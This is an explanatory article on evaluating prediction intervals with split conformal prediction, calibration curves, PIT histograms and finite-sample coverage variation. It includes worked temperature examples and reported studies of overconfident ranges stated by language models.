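# Checking the coverage of prediction intervals with calibration curves and hyper-rectangle volume

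## Prediction intervals and what their nominal coverage promises

A prediction interval is a range of values, computed from existing data, that should contain a future observation with a stated probability. A regression model (a model that predicts a number rather than a category) usually returns a single best guess, such as 17.0 °C for tomorrow's noon temperature. A 90% prediction interval around that guess, say 13.9 °C to 20.1 °C, shows how far off it may be. With enough past predictions and outcomes, anyone can test whether the stated probability is right. The usual test is a calibration curve, which plots how often the intervals contained the true value against how often they should have, over many probability levels. Intervals can contain nearly every outcome and still be too wide to be useful, so evaluators also measure their size. For one predicted quantity, size is the length of the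 interval. For several, it is the volume of the box, or hyper-rectangle, that their intervals form.

A prediction interval is meant to contain a future observation, whereas a confidence interval is for a fixed but unknown quantity, often a population mean. Confidence intervals narrow towards a point as data accumulate, but prediction intervals do not, because they must allow for the scatter of individual observations, which more data cannot remove. After thousands of rolls of a fair die, a confidence interval for the average roll is narrow and close to 3.5, while a prediction interval for the next roll still runs from about 1 to 6.

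The stated probability is the nominal coverage, or confidence level. Statisticians write it 1 − α, where α, the significance level, is the error rate the user accepts, so a 90% interval has α = 0.1. If X stands for the inputs of a new case, Y for its true value and C(X) for the interval, the claim is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Nominal coverage describes a procedure over repeated use. If a forecaster issues 1,000 intervals at the 90% level, about 900 or more should contain the outcome, though any single interval either contains its outcome or misses it. This coverage is averaged over all inputs, so the misses may be concentrated in certain kinds of cases. Conditional coverage is a stronger requirement because the rate must be the same for every kind of case.

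### Where intervals come from, and why the stated level can be wrong

In the simplest method, a neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each case, and the 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations to each side, as it would for a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Bayesian neural networks replace each fixed weight with a probability distribution, update those distributions on the data, and take the interval from the resulting spread of predictions. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with less computation by switching off random units at prediction time and repeating the prediction many times. Ensembles train several networks from different random starting points and use the spread of their predictions to estimate uncertainty. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes a version in which each network outputs its own mean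 and variance, and the total variance is the average of the variances plus the variance of the means. Quantile regression trains a model to output percentiles of the outcome directly, such as the 5th and 95th, without estimating the full distribution.

Each of these relies on an assumption that may be false. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, found a weakness in most of the main classes of method. Methods that assume Gaussian data generally give the wrong coverage when the data are not Gaussian. Exact Bayesian computation is infeasible for neural networks, so users rely on approximations. The spread of an ensemble often has no clear interpretation as a probability. Quantile regression has to estimate the tails of the distribution, where data are scarcest, and as *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes, it has no finite-sample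 coverage guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore treat all such outputs as heuristic, noting that a Gaussian network's standard deviation may be unreliable even with infinite data because real outcomes seldom follow the assumed distribution.

Actual coverage can fall far below the nominal level. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, tested six methods at a nominal 90% on five regression datasets, with training sets of 30 to 500 cases. The plain network with a Gaussian output had coverage near zero, and its predicted variance collapsed during training. These training sets are very small for deep learning, so the result is weak evidence of how the method usually performs.

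Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, compared Monte Carlo dropout with an ensemble of networks that predict how a steel bumper beam deforms in a crash, replacing a 15-minute physical simulation. Each method drew a band of two standard deviations around its mean prediction, which would contain about 95% of the simulated displacements if the predictive distribution were Gaussian and correct. The dropout band contained 100%, but this figure is imprecise because the test set had only five simulated crashes, each scored at 101 time steps, and neighbouring time steps of one crash are very similar. Chavare found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration (the match between actual and stated coverage) across the two methods, and disputes the common view that ensembles are the default gold standard. Disagreement among an ensemble's members doesn't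 reveal errors that they all make, and all ten members here had the same architecture and learned from the same 85 simulations.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction can start from any model, good or bad, and sets the length of its intervals from the model's errors on held-out data. Papadopoulos and colleagues first described it in 2002, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024). The procedure has four steps.

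1. Divide the data into a training set and a calibration set of n cases, and fit the model on the training set alone.
2. For each calibration case, compute a score that is large when the prediction was bad. The standard choice is the absolute error, |y − ŷ|, where ŷ is the prediction and y the true value.
3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call this threshold q.
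4. For a new case, output the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

Suppose a temperature model made these absolute errors on nine calibration days, in °C and sorted: 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.3, 3.1. Since n + 1 = 10, an 80% interval uses the eighth smallest error, 2.3 °C. If the model predicts 17.0 °C for a new day, the interval runs from 14.7 °C to 19.3 °C.

| Nominal coverage | k | Threshold q | Interval |
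|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1.1 | 15.9 to 18.1 °C |
| 80% | 8 | 2.3 | 14.7 to 19.3 °C |
| 90% | 9 | 3.1 | 13.9 to 20.1 °C |

The calibration days must lie outside the training set. A model fits its own training data too closely, so its errors there tend to be smaller than on new cases. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) warn in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* that intervals built from training errors can therefore fall far short of their stated coverage.

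### Why the coverage holds

The guarantee needs one assumption about the data, that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. This means they are equally likely to have arrived in any order, so the joint distribution of (Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁) is the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable, though they are not independent, so exchangeability is the weaker requirement. Data that drift over time violate the assumption, so we can learn little from nine calibration days in July about the errors to expect in January.

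The model and the score stay fixed after training, so the same calculation gives each of the ten days' errors, and exchangeable days give exchangeable errors. If we assume for now that no two errors are equal, the new day's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 10 (largest). The eighth smallest of the nine known errors is 2.3, so the new error falls below 2.3 exactly when its rank is between 1 and 8. The new temperature therefore lies inside the 80% interval with probability 8/10.

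For general n the same reasoning gives

P(new error ≤ q) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

because k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so coverage also stays below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Lei and colleagues proved both bounds. Ties between errors can only raise the coverage, so the lower bound survives them while the upper bound may not. With nine calibration cases the procedure can overshoot its level by up to ten percentage points, and with 999 by no more than a tenth of a point.

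The argument does not depend on the quality of the model or the shape of the error distribution. But the coverage it guarantees is an average over draws of the calibration set as well as over new cases, as Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) stress in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*. A user normally draws one calibration set and keeps its threshold. If those nine days happened to be easy to forecast, q is too small for every later prediction.

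The coverage guarantee depends on the data being exchangeable. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, conformal intervals stayed near 90% coverage on some datasets, but on two, concrete strength and yacht hydrodynamics, coverage moved well away from 90% as the training set grew. The theorem rules out a lasting shortfall when the data are exchangeable. A fixed test split that differs from the rest of the data would break that condition and could produce such a result, but so could an unlucky split of a small dataset.

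### Normalised scores: wider intervals for harder cases

With the absolute error as the score, every interval at a given level has the same length, 2q. That is wasteful when some cases are much easier to predict than others. The normalised score divides each error by an estimate σ(x) of how hard the case is:

score = |y − ŷ| / σ(x), which leads to the interval ŷ ± q·σ(x).

If q is 1.6, a settled summer day with σ = 0.5 gets an interval of ±0.8 °C, and a stormy one with σ = 2 gets ±3.2 °C. The rank argument applies to these scores as it does to plain errors, so the coverage guarantee still holds as long as σ does not depend on the calibration set.

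The estimate σ(x) can be the standard deviation from a Gaussian output, the spread of an ensemble or the variation under dropout. Calibration then replaces a textbook multiplier such as 1.64 with one measured on held-out cases. *Copula-Based Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (Messoudi, Destercke and Rousseau, 2021) describes another common choice, which is to train a small second network to predict the logarithm of the first model's absolute error. If that network outputs μ, the score is |y − ŷ| / (exp(μ) + β), where the user sets the constant β ≥ 0. A positive β keeps the score from becoming extremely large where the predicted error is close to zero, and a large β makes the intervals closer to equal in length.

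The version for quantile regression uses a score equal to the signed distance from the true value to the nearer end of the model's raw interval, positive outside the interval and negative inside. It then moves both ends outward by q, or inward if q is negative. Angelopoulos and Bates prefer this version where it is feasible, because a standard deviation estimated by a network isn't necessarily related to the percentiles that define an interval.

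### When the calibration set is too small

A 95% interval from the nine temperature errors needs k = ⌈0.95 × 10⌉ = 10, but there is no tenth error. The rule is then to set q to infinity, which makes the interval the whole real line.

By the rank argument, the largest of the nine known errors, 3.1, exceeds the unseen error with probability 9/10. Using it as the threshold instead therefore gives a 90% interval, whatever nominal level is stated. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains the rule by starting from an ideal threshold, the k-th smallest of all n + 1 errors, including the unseen one. Since the unseen error is unknown, the safe choice is to treat it as infinite. The threshold is then the k-th smallest known error for k up to n, and infinity for k = n + 1.

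The threshold is finite only when (1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, which rearranges to n ≥ 1/α − 1. A 90% interval therefore needs at least 9 calibration cases, a 95% interval 19, a 99% interval 99 and a 99.9% interval 999. With 98 cases, the 99% level gives k = ⌈98.01⌉ = 99, which exceeds the number of calibration errors. Even with 99 cases, the threshold is the largest calibration error, so a single outlier can set the length of every 99% interval. With 199 cases, the threshold is the second largest error.

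### Validity and efficiency

A prediction interval method is valid if its coverage is at least 1 − α (conservative validity) or exactly 1 − α (exact validity). Dewolf and colleagues give an example of a valid but meaningless method, which always outputs the full range of possible values. It is conservatively valid because its intervals always contain the true value. Requiring exact validity does not exclude meaningless methods either. A procedure that ignores the inputs and randomly outputs the whole real line 90% of the time, and an empty interval otherwise, has exactly 90% coverage.

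Coverage does not guarantee efficiency, or how small the intervals are. The simplest measure of efficiency is average interval length, and a single infinite interval makes that average infinite. Conformal prediction guarantees only validity, meaning correct coverage. Its efficiency depends on the model and the score. As a model improves, its errors shrink and its intervals generally do too. A useless score still gives correct coverage, but its sets are too large to act on.

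Chavare reported the mean width of the crash bands beside their coverage for this reason. The dropout bands that contained every simulated displacement averaged 12.6 to 15.3 mm in width, against peak displacements of roughly 175 to 185 mm, so they did not reach full coverage by being extremely wide. Still, coverage of 100% against a 95% target suggests that narrower bands might have been enough, though five test crashes are too few to determine how much narrower they could be.

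## The calibration curve and why it should follow the identity line

Chavare compared actual with nominal coverage only at the 95% level. Intervals with the right coverage at one level can have the wrong coverage at another. Suppose a model uses Gaussian intervals with the correct standard deviation, but the real errors follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped with heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its 95% intervals then contain 95% of outcomes, but its 50% intervals contain 58%. A calibration curve plots actual against nominal coverage at many levels.

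### Measuring coverage and drawing the curve

Empirical coverage is the share of test cases whose true value fell inside the interval. For m test cases with inputs x₁, …, xₘ and true values y₁, …, yₘ,

empirical coverage = (number of cases j with yⱼ ∈ C(xⱼ)) / m.

If a forecaster issues 90% intervals for 200 days and the temperature lands inside 171 of them, the empirical coverage is 85.5%. Coverage should be measured on fresh cases, because split conformal intervals have close to nominal coverage on their own calibration set by construction, whether or not they will work on new data. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) proposed a calibration plot for regression modelled on the one for classifiers, and also recommends keeping the diagnostic data separate from the training and calibration data.

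The curve takes four steps.

1. Choose a set of nominal levels, such as 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, with extra levels near the top if users will rely on high ones.
2. At each level, build the interval for every test case, using the same fitted model and the same calibration set throughout.
3. At each level, compute the empirical coverage over all test cases.
4. Plot empirical coverage (vertical axis) against nominal coverage (horizontal axis), and add the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

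Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret (2026), in *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, applied this procedure to polynomials that stand in for a slow computer simulation. They chose seven levels from 50% to 95%, because engineers mostly want high coverage, and measured coverage on 1,000 test points at each level. They repeated the experiment 100 times with new training data. The bootstrap, which trains many copies of the polynomial on resampled data and builds intervals from the spread of their predictions, gave a curve below the diagonal on both test functions. The curves reached the diagonal for two conformal methods that refit the model many times instead of setting data aside.

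Hatstatt and colleagues also drew the curve for a faulty version of their method. The sparse form of the method first selects which polynomial terms to keep. As a shortcut, they made this selection once, on the original data, and reused it in every refit. Average coverage then fell well below the nominal level. The rank argument behind conformal coverage requires the procedure to treat all cases alike, but the selection had used the training cases and not the new one.

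### Why the target is the diagonal

If the intervals are exactly valid at every level, the calibration curve follows the identity line, apart from chance variation in a finite test set. A second derivation, starting from individual test cases, shows how to interpret the shape of a curve that leaves the line.

Intervals are nested if the interval at a higher level always contains the one at a lower level. Gaussian intervals are nested, and so are split conformal intervals with a fixed score. With nested intervals, the critical level of a test case is the lowest level at which the interval contains the true value, and the interval also contains that value at every higher level.

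Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, give the example of a model that predicts the remaining life of a bearing as 120 ± 15 weeks, with 95% confidence. For a Gaussian, 15 weeks is 1.96 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 7.7 weeks. If the bearing fails after 128 weeks, the failure time is 1.05 standard deviations from the prediction. The 60% interval doesn't reach 128 weeks, but the 80% interval does. The critical level, at which the interval just reaches 128 weeks, is about 70%.

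Let V be the critical level of a randomly chosen test case. The interval at level c contains the true value exactly when V ≤ c, so

coverage at level c = P(V ≤ c).

The right-hand side is the cumulative distribution function of V, which gives the probability that V is at most c. Coverage equals the nominal level for every c exactly when P(V ≤ c) = c for every c, which means V is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The curve therefore follows the identity line when the critical levels are uniform, with a tenth of the cases below 10%, another tenth between 10% and 20%, and so on.

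The curve is also quicker to draw this way, because it needs only one critical level per test case instead of a grid of levels. For example, if five test cases have critical levels of 12%, 35%, 41%, 70% and 93%, coverage is 3/5 at the 50% level and 4/5 at the 90% level.

The idea also applies to prediction sets that aren't intervals. *Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods* (2019) describes conformal methods using a family of sets that grow with a "radius". The score is the smallest radius at which the set contains the true value, and converting that radius to a probability gives the critical level.

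A curve above the line means that the intervals contain the true value more often than stated and could usually be shorter. Forecasters call intervals overconfident when the curve is below the line, because they contain the true value less often than stated.

### The probability integral transform and conformal p-values

Some models output a whole predictive distribution, with cumulative distribution function F. The probability integral transform (PIT) of a test case with outcome y is F(y), the probability that the model assigned to values no larger than y. If the predictive distributions are correct and continuous, the PIT values are uniform, because P(F(Y) ≤ u) is the probability that Y falls below the u-quantile, which is u.

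The central interval at level c leaves out equal probability on each side, so it runs from the (1 − c)/2 quantile to the (1 + c)/2 quantile. It contains y when F(y) lies between those two numbers, which gives

critical level = |2F(y) − 1|.

The bearing that failed after 128 weeks has a PIT value of 0.85, and one that failed after 112 weeks would have 0.15. Both have a critical level of 70%, because the absolute value doesn't depend on which side of the median the outcome fell. Uniform PIT values always give uniform critical levels, but some non-uniform PIT values do too.

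Forecasters often plot the PIT values as a histogram, which should be flat. According to *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020), a U shape indicates distributions that are too narrow, because too many outcomes land in the tails, and a hump in the middle indicates distributions that are too wide. An L or J shape, with outcomes piled at one end, indicates bias. If a forecaster publishes only a set of quantiles, the exact PIT values are unavailable, but users can still count how many outcomes fell between each pair of adjacent quantiles. The histogram contains the same information as a plot of its running total, as *Comparison of Stochastic Claims Reserving Models in Insurance* (2015) points out.

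Split conformal prediction has no predictive distribution, but it has a close counterpart to the PIT. Take a candidate value y with score s. Its conformal p-value is the share of the n + 1 scores, counting its own, that are at least as large as s:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1).

The interval at level 1 − α consists of the values with p > α, so the critical level of the true value is 1 − p. In the temperature example, where the forecast is 17.0 °C, suppose the temperature reaches 18.0 °C. The error is 1.0 °C, and five of the nine calibration errors are at least as large, so p = (5 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.6 and the critical level is 40%. Every interval with a level above 40% contains 18.0 °C, including the 50% interval, whose upper end is 18.1 °C.

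If the days are exchangeable and no errors are tied, the new error is equally likely to have any rank, so here the critical level is 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, with probability 1/10 each. Averaged over many calibration sets, the curve is a staircase that touches the diagonal at every multiple of 10% and lies above it in between. For example, coverage is 90% at a nominal level of 85%. With many more calibration cases, the steps become too small to see.

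### When intervals are not nested

Quantile regression estimates each percentile separately, so the estimates may come out in the wrong order and the intervals may not be nested. Suppose a model puts one day's 5th percentile at 14.2 °C and its 10th percentile at 13.8 °C. The 90% interval then starts above the 80% interval, and a temperature of 14.0 °C can fall inside the 80% interval but outside the 90% interval. That day has no single critical level. It also has no PIT value, because the percentiles don't form a distribution function.

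Even when intervals at different levels cross, the calibration curve should follow the identity line, because the coverage at each level can be right or wrong on its own. But the curve is no longer a cumulative distribution, which never falls, because the coverage of crossing intervals can drop as the nominal level rises. A drop on the same test cases is a sign that some intervals cross. Computing the curve for crossing intervals also requires counting hits at each level separately instead of sorting one number per case.

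Conformal calibration doesn't automatically prevent crossing. If a user fits a new pair of percentiles for each level and then shifts both by that level's threshold, the resulting intervals can still cross, although the coverage guarantee holds at each level. Starting from one fixed raw interval and varying only the threshold keeps them nested. Some developers instead build the ordering into the model. *NanoForecast v0.5* (Kishore, 2026) describes a forecaster that predicts the median and four non-negative distances, which it adds or subtracts in turn to get the 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles, so the percentiles cannot cross.

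### A worked example of overconfidence

Suppose that a model's errors are Gaussian and centred on zero, but its stated standard deviation is too small by a factor of 1.5. At level c the model extends its interval by z stated standard deviations to each side, where z is the usual Gaussian multiplier. That is only z/1.5 true standard deviations, so

coverage at level c = 2Φ(z/1.5) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

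| Nominal coverage | Multiplier z | Actual coverage | Stated share of misses | Actual share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| 80% | 1.28 | 61% | 20% | 39% |
| 90% | 1.64 | 73% | 10% | 27% |
| 95% | 1.96 | 81% | 5% | 19% |
| 99% | 2.58 | 91% | 1% | 9% |

The curve lies below the diagonal everywhere between its two ends. The gap is widest near the 80% level, at 19 percentage points, and shrinks to 8 points at 99%. The smaller gap is still serious for a user who relies on the 99% intervals, because misses are about nine times as common as stated. Errors are hard to see in the top right corner of a calibration curve on ordinary axes, so at high levels it is better to compare the stated and actual miss rates.

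If the model instead overstated its standard deviation by the same factor, the curve would lie above the line, with 69% coverage at the 50% level and 99% at the 90% level. In the heavy-tailed example from the start of this section, the model has the right spread but assumes the wrong distribution shape. Its curve is above the line at middle levels, meets it near 95%, and is slightly below it at 99%, where coverage is 98%.

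### The quantile curve

Kuleshov and colleagues instead plot, for each chosen probability p, the share of test cases whose true value lies at or below the model's p-quantile. Each point therefore tests an interval from minus infinity up to the quantile. In terms of the PIT, this quantile curve is the cumulative distribution of the values F(y), whereas the central-interval curve is the cumulative distribution of the critical levels |2F(y) − 1|. Both should follow the identity line, and both are often called "calibration curves".

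An overconfident model's central-interval curve lies below the diagonal, while its quantile curve crosses the diagonal in the middle. Its 10% quantile is too close to the centre, so more than 10% of outcomes fall below it, and its 90% quantile is also too close to the centre, so fewer than 90% do. Dai, Adhikari and Wen (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning*, describe the quantile curve as above the diagonal at low probabilities and below it at high ones. Underconfidence reverses this pattern. They also warn that the usual method computes quantiles from a predicted mean and variance by assuming a Gaussian, which may not match the data. A poor curve may then reflect the assumed shape and not the variance.

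Kishore's small time-series model, with 6.5 million parameters, gives a real example of each. Kishore measured the quantiles of two versions on six standard datasets of transformer temperatures, exchange rates, electricity use and road traffic. The table shows the share of outcomes at or below each quantile, next to the values for the worked example above.

| Quantile level | Spread understated by 1.5 (theory) | NanoForecast v0.5 | NanoForecast v0.3 |
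|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.6% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 32.7% | 30.8% | 11.9% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 45.4% | 43.7% |
| 75% | 67.3% | 59.5% | 75.9% |
| 90% | 80.4% | 71.4% | 93.1% |

Version 0.3 was mostly underconfident, and version 0.5 is overconfident. Between the two versions, Kishore fixed three faults in the training procedure. The fixes cut the average forecast error by 44% but made the intervals too narrow. Kishore advises using the new quantiles only to compare how uncertain different steps are, not as probabilities.

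Subtraction turns a quantile curve into a central-interval curve. If Q(p) is the height of the quantile curve at p, then

central coverage at level c = Q((1 + c)/2) − Q((1 − c)/2).

For version 0.5, the 80% interval covers 71.4 − 20.1 = 51.3% of outcomes, and the 50% interval covers 59.5 − 30.8 = 28.7%. The forecasts are too narrow, and they also run somewhat low, since more outcomes lie above the 80% interval (28.6%) than below it (20.1%). The low bias can't be seen from the coverage alone, because the subtraction removes the difference between the two sides.

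In an extreme case, the central-interval curve can lie on the diagonal even though every forecast is too low. Suppose a model's Gaussian temperature forecasts predict the distribution of error sizes exactly, but the day is always warmer than predicted. Every central interval then has its stated coverage, but every miss is on the warm side. The quantile curve shows the bias, because it stays at zero up to the median and then climbs steeply, reaching 50% at the 75% quantile and 100% only at the end.

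Bias affects both curves, but not equally. If outcomes are on average half a standard deviation above the forecasts, the 90% interval still covers 85.8% of them, only slightly below its stated level. However, 12.6% of outcomes lie above the interval and 1.6% below it, instead of the stated 5% on each side. Anyone who cares about only one side, such as the designer of a flood barrier, needs the quantile curve.

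### Plots that look similar

Papers on conformal prediction often plot the observed error rate against the significance level α. Both axes are then one minus the corresponding coverage, so the plot is the central-interval curve rotated by 180 degrees about the centre of the plot. The target is still the diagonal, but overconfident intervals now lie above it, and high-confidence intervals are at the left-hand end. In the worked example, the point for the 90% interval moves from (90%, 73%) to (10%, 27%). Readers should check the axis labels before deciding which side of the line indicates overconfidence.

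Dai and colleagues describe another diagram whose ideal curve is the diagonal. It groups test cases into bins by predicted standard deviation and plots the typical error in each bin against the typical predicted standard deviation. Both axes are in the units of the predicted quantity, such as °C or weeks. The diagram tests whether the predicted spread matches the errors in each bin, and it does not use coverage levels.

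### Recalibration by isotonic regression

A measured quantile curve can also be used to correct the model's predicted probabilities. Kuleshov and colleagues compute the PIT value F(y) for each case in a calibration set, along with the share of cases whose PIT value is no larger. They then use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases, to fit a function R that maps each PIT value to that share, and replace each predicted probability F(y) with R(F(y)). If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the model's 95% quantile, that quantile becomes the 80% quantile. In the worked example, the corrected 90% quantile is the model's original 97% quantile. The method guarantees calibration only in the limit of plentiful independent data, whereas conformal prediction has a finite-sample guarantee.

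On each of eight small public datasets, this correction lowered the calibration error (a sum of squared gaps between the curve and the diagonal) of a Bayesian neural network, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. For Bayesian linear regression, it lowered the error on six datasets and raised it slightly on the other two, where the original error was already fairly low.

### Intervals stated by language models

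Language models can write a prediction interval when asked for a range at a given confidence level. This procedure does not use past errors to set the range, so the calibration curve directly tests whether the ranges have the stated coverage. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several models 500 estimation questions from Science Olympiad contests, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The correct answers are powers of ten, and the models had to give a range of powers at each of several confidence levels.

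The curves were nearly flat. For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the 90% intervals covered 63% of the answers, the 95% intervals 59% and the 99% intervals 64%. Across models, the 99% intervals averaged 65% coverage. Nested intervals on the same questions could not produce the dip at 95%, but the model received each request separately, so a 95% interval could be narrower than the 90% interval for the same question.

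Epstein and colleagues propose that a model behaves as if it had access to only a random slice of its own distribution, holding a share β of the probability, and took its percentiles from that slice. An interval at level c then contains a share βc of the full distribution. If the full distribution is correct, the calibration curve is a straight line from the origin with slope β, and coverage never exceeds β. Setting β to 0.65 gives coverage of 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, within a few points of the measured values. However, all three levels are close to 100%, so these measurements cannot distinguish a line of slope 0.65 from a flat curve.

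They also built intervals for GPT-4o-mini from the probabilities it assigned to each possible answer, without asking it to state a range. These intervals covered 85%, 89% and 90% at the same three levels. The model's probabilities were considerably better calibrated than its stated ranges, so much of the shortfall came from how it turned its uncertainty into a stated range.

Those were small, cheap models even in 2025. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) tested eleven larger, newer models on 1,000 questions about future quantities, such as the size of the 2025 silver deficit, and let them search a collection of news articles. Coverage of the 90% intervals ranged from 61.5% (DeepSeek v3.2) to 79.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Newer models had higher coverage than their predecessors from the same company, so these figures may soon be out of date.

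Qin and Andriushchenko also asked three of the models for intervals at the 80%, 90% and 95% levels, giving them background information but no search tool. All three curves lay below the diagonal, and the gap widened as the level rose. Understating the spread by a constant factor, as in the worked example, cannot fully explain this, because with Gaussian errors the gap would narrow from 19 points at the 80% level to 14 at the 95% level. The slice hypothesis predicts a widening gap, but errors with heavy enough tails would also produce one.

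Coverage can be much lower when the questions concern obscure statistics. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for figures such as the percentage of Germans who score extremely high in conscientiousness. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting, and more reasoning did not consistently improve coverage. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, also found that every model's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, though some runs had as few as seven tasks.

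Epstein and colleagues and Hobor and colleagues both then applied split conformal prediction to the stated ranges, and coverage rose close to the nominal level in most cases. Hobor and colleagues used a normalised score, with the width of the stated interval as the measure of difficulty. They calibrated separately for every combination of model, reasoning setting and dataset, so some groups had fewer than 15 calibration cases, which is too few for a finite threshold at the 95% level.

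## How far from the line is too far

Even a perfectly calibrated model almost never produces a curve exactly on the diagonal, because every test set is finite. To judge a gap, an evaluator has to know how large a gap chance alone would produce.

### Chance variation at one level

The simplest case is a fixed interval rule, such as a network that always extends its interval 1.64 predicted standard deviations to each side. If the rule's true coverage is p and the m test cases are independent, each case is a hit with probability p. The number of hits then has a binomial distribution, and

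standard deviation of empirical coverage = √(p(1 − p)/m).

With 1,000 test cases and true coverage of 90%, measured coverage has a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points, so about 95% of test sets would give a figure between 88.1% and 91.9%. For the forecaster whose 90% intervals contained 171 of 200 temperatures, the standard deviation is 2.1 points. If the true coverage were 90%, 171 or fewer temperatures would fall inside the intervals only about 3% of the time.

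Epstein and colleagues tested language models on 500 questions, so by the same formula each of their coverage figures has a standard deviation of about 2 points. GPT-4o-mini's 63% coverage at the 90% level is much too low to be chance, but the drop to 59% at the 95% level could be noise.

The formula fails when test cases depend on each other. Chavare's 505 scored points came from only five crashes. If the points were independent, the standard deviation around 95% would be 1.0 percentage point. If the time steps within each crash were all hits or all misses, there would be only five independent cases, and the standard deviation would be 9.7 percentage points. The actual value is somewhere between these two.

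### When the calibration set is random too

In split conformal prediction, true coverage also depends on which calibration set the user happened to draw. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) isolates this effect by assuming an infinite test set, so only the calibration set can cause variation in coverage.

Assume that the scores are independent and have a continuous distribution. Replace each calibration score by the share of all possible scores that lie below it. These shares are uniform between 0 and 1, like the PIT values of a correct model. The threshold q is the k-th smallest calibration score, so the true coverage is the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. That quantity has a beta distribution:

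true coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉.

The mean of the true coverage is k/(n + 1), the average coverage from the rank argument. For the 80% interval built from nine temperature errors, true coverage follows a Beta(8, 2) distribution, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. About one in five sets of nine days would give an "80%" interval whose true coverage is below 70%. For 30 calibration cases and a 90% level, Ramos and colleagues calculate that true coverage falls below 85% with probability 0.15 and below 80% with probability 0.04.

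A finite test set adds binomial noise to this, and the result is a beta-binomial distribution. Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, proved that for exchangeable data without tied scores this distribution is exact and depends only on n, m and α, not on the model or the data. Angelopoulos and Bates give its variance, which in the notation used here is

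k(n + 1 − k)(n + m + 1) / (m(n + 1)²(n + 2)).

This is close to p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m), so the calibration set and the test set contribute in the same way. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 cases in each set, k is 901, and each set alone contributes a standard deviation of 0.95 points. Variances add, so the total standard deviation is 1.34 points.

With 100 calibration cases, k is 91 and the calibration set contributes a standard deviation of 2.96 points. The total standard deviation with 1,000 test cases is 3.10 points, and even an infinite test set would only reduce it to 2.96. Measured coverage of 87% is therefore unremarkable with 100 calibration cases, but it is more than two standard deviations low with 1,000 calibration cases.

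The hits are not independent, because every test case faces the same threshold. Marques F.'s proof shows that if j of the first i test cases were hits, the next one is a hit with probability (k + j)/(n + 1 + i). In the nine-day example, the first new day is a hit with probability 8/10. After a hit, the probability rises to 9/11, or 82%. After a miss, it drops to 8/11, or 73%, because a miss suggests that the calibration days were easy and the threshold is too small.

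Marques F. also computed how many calibration cases are needed to keep true coverage close to 90% with 95% probability. Staying within 5 percentage points takes 128 cases, within 1 point takes 3,448, and within half a point takes 13,821. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases for most purposes, which typically gives true coverage between 88% and 92%.

A user who can't accept a roughly even chance that true coverage is below the stated level can ask for a stronger guarantee. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) describes tolerance regions, which have coverage of at least 1 − ε for at least a share 1 − δ of all calibration sets. The beta distribution determines how far to raise k, the rank of the calibration score used as the threshold. For true coverage of at least 90% with probability 95%, a calibration set of 1,000 needs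 the 916th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 901st. This raises average coverage to 91.5% and makes the intervals longer.

### Repeated splits and folds

Researchers often divide the same data into calibration and test sets many times and average the coverage, which Angelopoulos and Bates recommend as a check on the code. The user computes all the scores once, shuffles them R times, and compares the average coverage with k/(n + 1). The standard deviation of that average is the single-trial standard deviation divided by √R. With a 90% target, 1,000 calibration cases, 1,000 test cases and 100 splits, it is 0.13 points, so an average of 89% would point to a bug.

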